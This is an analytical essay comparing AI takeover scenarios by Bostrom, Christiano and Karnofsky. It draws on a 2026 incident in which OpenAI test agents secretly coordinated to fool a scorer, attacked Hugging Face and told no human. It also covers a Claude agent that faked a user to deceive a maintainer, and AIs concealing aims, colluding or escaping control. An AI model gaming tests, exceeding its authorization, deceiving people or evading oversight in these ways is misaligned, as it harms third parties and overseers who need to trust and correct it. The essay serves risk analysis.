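In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents well below superintelligence worked together against their developer's wishes. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorization.

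*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' cooperation. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt for the safety group Redwood Research. They found that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to seize power. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

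The agents seemed to divide up the work easily. Some became coordinators and handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents split into smaller jobs. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others. Several risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, sometimes after heavy pressure from other agents. Many recognized that the attack was outside their assignment, but only a handful considered telling a human, and none did.

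The coordination was also clumsy at times. Agents overwrote each other's work and posted under the wrong names. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but held them back because they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, which made much of their effort unnecessary.

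These findings make Karnofsky's premise more believable in one respect, because hundreds of agents formed a working organization within days, with no superintelligence in charge and no instruction to do so. But about 95% of the attackers were copies of the same research model, and nearly all the rest were another OpenAI model. They were all trying to get past the same scorer, so helping the group often helped them too. OpenAI also trains its models to collaborate, and it found that some had learned during training to do so through unofficial channels. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would unite, which Karnofsky considers the harder problem.

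There are two further reasons for caution. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. They warn that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. The agents also worked without the protections that OpenAI gives its public products. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual setup and instructions could make models more than a hundred times less likely to break into computer systems during the same kind of evaluation.

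### Would people act on a warning?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts that people would act in time. He points out that civil wars also have warning signs, yet people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. By 2025 he had come to think that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong until it was writing everyone's code, much like the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

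Although the OpenAI agents did not wait like this, their developer still reacted slowly. On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were already passing messages during a similar test, but the responders decided not to stop the test. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut that system down, made repairs and let testing resume two days later. The incident responders did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19.

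OpenAI then acted more firmly, and by July 25 it had stopped training and running the research model, which showed that it could still shut the model down. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also slowed its research to improve security. But these agents had no headquarters, and they were mostly trying to fool a scorer rather than the people who could shut them down.

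Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks people may not get such a clear warning shot again. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that by about February 2027, AI agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. It could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. The percentage is her impression, and her forecast covers agents' abilities but not their goals. The hidden operation she describes would be much like Karnofsky's headquarters, and would run on servers the company was paying for.

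## Which assumptions a takeover needs: the accounts compared

The three authors describe similar outcomes, but they need different things to be true along the way.

| | Bostrom | Christiano, Part I | Christiano, Part II | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | One | Many, in different jobs | Many, in different jobs | Hundreds of millions or more |
| Ability relative to people | Far beyond all of humanity | Better than people in their own fields | Good enough to outthink the people policing them | About human level |
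| Speed | Probably minutes to years | Gradual | Gradual, perhaps ending in a sudden crash | Left open, though the number of AIs grows quickly |
| How widely AI is already used | In transport and armies, with people in charge | Throughout business and government | Throughout business, government and armies | Throughout the economy in his main case |
| Why AIs act against people | Power helps with almost any final goal | They pursue proxies | Training happened to favor influence-seekers | Assumed for the sake of argument |
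| Whether they conceal it | Yes | They hide bad results but have no secret plan | Yes, while cooperation pays | Yes, until they can act together |
| When it becomes irreversible | When one AI has a decisive strategic advantage | At no clear moment | When society could no longer recover from many systems failing together | When AIs have a base that people can't shut down |

In 2021 Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, two researchers on AI risk, sorted takeover scenarios by three variables: speed, meaning whether AI ability suddenly jumps far beyond what past progress would suggest; whether one system takes over or many do; and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. In this scheme Bostrom's four-phase takeover is fast, involves one AI and works with either kind of misalignment. Both parts of Christiano's post are slow and involve many AIs, with outer misalignment in Part I and inner misalignment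 in Part II. Karnofsky's account, written a year later, doesn't fit neatly because he leaves speed and motive open.

Clarke and Martin doubt that the kind of misalignment matters much in Bostrom's scenario, since an AI able to seize the world would seek power either way. It matters more in slow scenarios, because the further the AIs' goals are from what people want, the sooner they would benefit from taking control and the more visible accidents they are likely to cause first. Systems scored on a rich set of measures have to keep the world looking good to people, which systems with unrelated goals have no reason to do. Clarke and Martin therefore gave roughly even odds that the AIs in Part I would leave some humans alone.

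Neither Bostrom's four phases nor Christiano's post covers some combinations of the variables. In AI researcher Andrew Critch's "flash economy" scenario, for example, several AIs become superintelligent within months and agree to divide the Earth among themselves.

### One AI or many

Bostrom first assumes that one system gets far ahead of everyone else. Christiano and Karnofsky both drop this assumption. Part I of Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" assumes instead that people come to depend on AI. Each system raises its own score, and people lose control of the combined result even though the systems never agree on a plan. This is easier to believe than one system getting far ahead, because it could happen even if a dozen companies sold equally good AI.

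Karnofsky's replacement is more demanding because it requires AIs to work together, including AIs from rival developers. Christiano's Part II can happen without an agreement among AIs, since accidental failures can set each other off. But Clarke and Martin point out that AIs that have similar goals or are good at cooperating could pool their abilities and take control sooner.

One AI can become dominant without a sudden jump in AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, described how in a 2019 scenario he called a "soft takeoff". AI progress is much faster than today, and many misaligned systems spread through the economy, each with some reason to obey the rules. Then one of them buys more hardware than its rivals and puts more effort into improving itself. Its research speeds up and its lead widens until it can defeat all opposition. This is the same outcome Bostrom described,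 except that AI has already transformed the world by the time it happens.

How plausible this is depends on how much a head start is worth. If AI sped up progress a hundredfold, a project one year ahead would have the equivalent of a hundred-year lead today. But if everything else sped up equally, including rivals' ability to copy ideas, a one-year lead would be as hard to gain as a hundred-year lead is now. Clarke and Martin expect something in between, because ideas spread partly through human institutions, which AI would speed up less than it speeds up research. Faster progress should therefore make a single winner somewhat more likely.

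It is also unclear how big a lead would be enough. Economic reasoning suggests that a project would need a large share of the world's output or computing power to beat everyone else. Clarke and Martin cite Hitler as a counterexample, since he controlled a tiny share of the world's resources in 1920 and much of Europe twenty years later. But an alliance then defeated him, as someone who expects a balance of power would predict.

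### Self-improvement or pressure to continue

Bostrom's second assumption is that the takeover happens fast because the AI improves itself, which explains why nobody stops it. In the scenario in Christiano's 2019 post, people have years to react, so he needs another explanation. He argues that they are under competitive pressure, because a company or country that holds back falls behind.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, noted that some slow scenarios require this pressure to be stronger than it has ever been. If AI systems cause a series of worsening accidents, the pressure must be strong enough that people keep deploying them anyway. Martin compared such a story to an alternate history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where they offered a temporary advantage, and destroyed each other in the 1950s.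 In fact, both governments saw the larger danger and held back.

Part I survives this objection fairly well, because little goes visibly wrong in it and people have few disasters to ignore. Part II is more vulnerable, since its influence-seeking systems sometimes fail badly and people have to keep responding inadequately. The most vulnerable scenario is Critch's "production web", in which automated companies maximize output until they use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, because this would take years and people could watch it happen.

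Much also depends on how well quick fixes work, which Martin calls the "hackability" of alignment. If they work very well, people repair each failure and keep control. If they hardly work at all, early systems may cause so much trouble that people refuse to deploy more. The slow scenarios need a middle case, where fixes keep everyone confident for years and then stop working once the systems are powerful. Martin argued that AI development was heading for this middle case, narrow as it looks, because the best workable method he knew of was to train systems to make things look good to people, as in Christiano's 2021 story.

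The attack on Hugging Face was a warning shot and a small test of this competitive pressure. Weeks later, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) reported in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic still intended to hand most of the work of AI development to AI, with less human oversight. That makes competitive pressure on that scale easy to believe. But one cyberattack is far from the series of escalating disasters Carlsmith had in mind, and nobody knows whether companies would continue through those.

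Karnofsky replaces self-improvement with growth in the number of AIs. In one respect, this is easier to believe than an intelligence explosion, because copying a finished program requires hardware but no scientific discovery.

### How capable the AIs have to be

Karnofsky set out to remove Bostrom's third assumption, that the AI becomes superintelligent. He relies instead on many AIs coordinating with each other. Christiano's post weakens the assumption too. His AIs need to understand their own fields better than people do, but no single AI needs to outperform civilization.

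Martin's comparison of the scenarios suggests that the more power people hand over, the less capable AIs have to be to take the rest. Bostrom's AI starts with almost nothing, so it needs abilities that nobody can match. The AIs in Christiano's 2021 story already run factories and drones when they turn on people. The AIs in Part I don't need to be able to seize power, because people have given it to them. A scenario without superintelligence therefore depends more on human decisions. Relying on those decisions seems reasonable where companies and armies already want to automate, but not for a single AI that has escaped onto the internet.

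Martin also considered an AI that has one exceptional skill, such as hacking, manipulation or designing a deadly technology, but is not superior in general. It could win only if society had a serious weakness in that area. He thought some such weaknesses exist, but that there might be hard limits on how persuasive anything can be.

### Secrecy and the moment of attack

The fourth assumption, that the AI hides its aims and follows a long-range plan, is the hardest to remove. Karnofsky keeps it, and Part II of Christiano's account keeps a looser form of it. Only Part I does without it, because its police system hides crimes just to raise its score.

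An incident from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute shows that this kind of deception is possible. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that a Claude agent working on an assigned challenge posted malicious code to a public software site. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent created a fake user to argue that its code was reasonable. It lied to a person to finish a task, and needed no ambition beyond that. So Part I's replacement is easier to believe than a patient conspirator, though it explains less about how AIs could defeat people who fought back.

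Patience would also change what warnings people get. Suppose an AI that runs a factory could collude with an AI auditor to report false earnings. If both systems think only about the next report, they may try it and get caught. If both plan far ahead from the start, they will wait, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Clarke and Martin note that there might then be very few warning shots.

Bostrom's fifth assumption is a distinct moment of attack. Karnofsky also assumes an open conflict, which follows a long build-up. Christiano's Part II allows either a crash or a quiet loss of authority. In his Part I, dependence on AI again removes the need for a decisive moment. The gradual version is easier to believe but much harder to recognize, since people could disagree for years about whether it had happened.

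Christiano has since given a definition that avoids this problem. In a lecture quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he said a takeover has happened when AI systems "call the shots" and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one individual trying to stop the US military. This definition depends on what would happen if people tried to regain control, so the AIs need never attack anyone. Shulman's objection to the 2019 post still applies, however, because something would have to make the attempt fail.

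### A world already full of AI

The sixth assumption is that the world around the AI is still much like today's. Christiano drops it in both parts of his post, as do Kokotajlo in his scenario and Karnofsky in his main case. They assume instead that AI is widely used, which is the easiest of the replacement assumptions to believe because companies are already adopting AI as fast as they find it profitable.

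Widespread use helps people as well as AIs, because it gives people years of experience with systems that go wrong, and other AI systems that might help fix them. Carlsmith thought that the features of the classic scenario can make an important difference to the risk, but that serious risks can arise without them.

### What researchers thought in 2021

Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future, and to say how it had probably happened. They sent the survey to 135 people, mostly at organizations that work on these risks, and 75 answered.

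On average, the surveyed researchers gave 16% to a scenario like Bostrom's, 18% to Christiano's Part I and 16% to his Part II. They gave 26% to war and misuse of AI by people, and about 25% to other scenarios, several of which were variations on the first three. As a group, then, they did not think either of Christiano's scenarios was much more likely than Bostrom's. Similar averages can hide strong disagreement between individuals, and the figures don't show how likely respondents thought any catastrophe was. The figures also predate ChatGPT, and nobody had yet seen hundreds of AI agents organize a cyberattack.

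### Christiano's position in November 2026

Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, and his public estimates of the risk have risen since. He gave the first in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). In November he gave more at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and in a podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
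|---|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4% |
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November | Takeover within one year | None stated | About 10% |
| November | Takeover within one year | Developers go at full speed | Significantly more than 10% |
| November | Takeover within three years | Development continues as fast as possible | Roughly even odds |
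| November | Superintelligence within one year | No slowdown | About one in three |

Christiano's one-year estimate more than doubled in about two months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. She notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. The two three-year figures are harder to compare, because the one from September allows for the chance that people slow down. He described his September numbers as subjective beliefs, not based on a precise model.

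In November he put the risk of a takeover within a year above 10% and the chance of superintelligence at one in three. If such a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply that he thinks superintelligence, if it arrived, would have at least a 30% chance of leading to a takeover before the year is out.

Christiano's explanation begins with an intelligence explosion, set off by AI that can do all the work of AI research. He wrote in September that fully automating this research could take several months to several years. After that, he thought, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made since the Transformer, the 2017 design underlying modern language models. He expects the motive for a takeover to come, as in Cotra's story, from reward-based training, which could leave agents pursuing goals that were only correlated with reward.

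The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes how the takeover might go. In this scenario, a group of rogue agents inside an AI company gains effective control of it and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies, all more capable than people, take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the US government. In the lectures, Christiano also discussed the politics of a takeover, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. The AIs could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government tried to shut them down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether AI was the problem or whether the government or a technology company was abusing it.

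This scenario restores Bostrom's assumptions about speed and superintelligence almost completely, and it again includes a recognizable attack. Because the takeover could happen within a year or so, the world would still be fairly close to today's, although AI agents would already be doing much of the work inside AI companies. The scenario also restores concealment in part. Christiano says that current systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior, but his scenario doesn't require an AI that has had a secret goal from the start.

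It does not restore the single AI with a long lead. There are many agents, as in Karnofsky's argument, and they start inside a company with close rivals. Christiano thinks leads are fragile. He told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, because an adversary could steal the methods and race ahead while the company that invented them slowed down for safety. In Clarke and Martin's terms, he has moved from a slow scenario to a fast one, both with many AIs.

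In 2019 his median outcome was success. His roughly even odds of a takeover within three years are much worse, but they apply only if development continues at full speed, and in September he still thought a takeover in that time was unlikely overall. He has changed his mind less about what a fast takeoff would lead to than about how likely it is, since he had already written in 2019 that a fast takeoff would move him back toward the stereotyped image.

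Other forecasters disagree about the speed. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will make AIs more competent than any human expert. His opponent, the researcher Ege Erdil, puts the chance at around 20% and doesn't expect full automation until about 2040. If Erdil is right, the slow scenarios become relevant again, because people would have more time to adapt to AI but also to become dependent on it.

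The last step of Christiano's scenario is also open to doubt. Jake Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than people in AI safety suggest, and that AI agents escaping from tests or hacking companies are probably not the first steps toward it. He worries more about poorly controlled AI that armies deploy themselves. He quotes Cotra's account of how rogue agents might still gain military power, which is that governments and militaries may depend fully on an AI company's systems by the time the agents control it. But armies usually take years to adopt new equipment, and Christiano thinks a takeover could come within a year. The faster AI improves, the less time people have to give it control of weapons, and the more the AIs would need the overwhelming ability that Bostrom gave his superintelligence.
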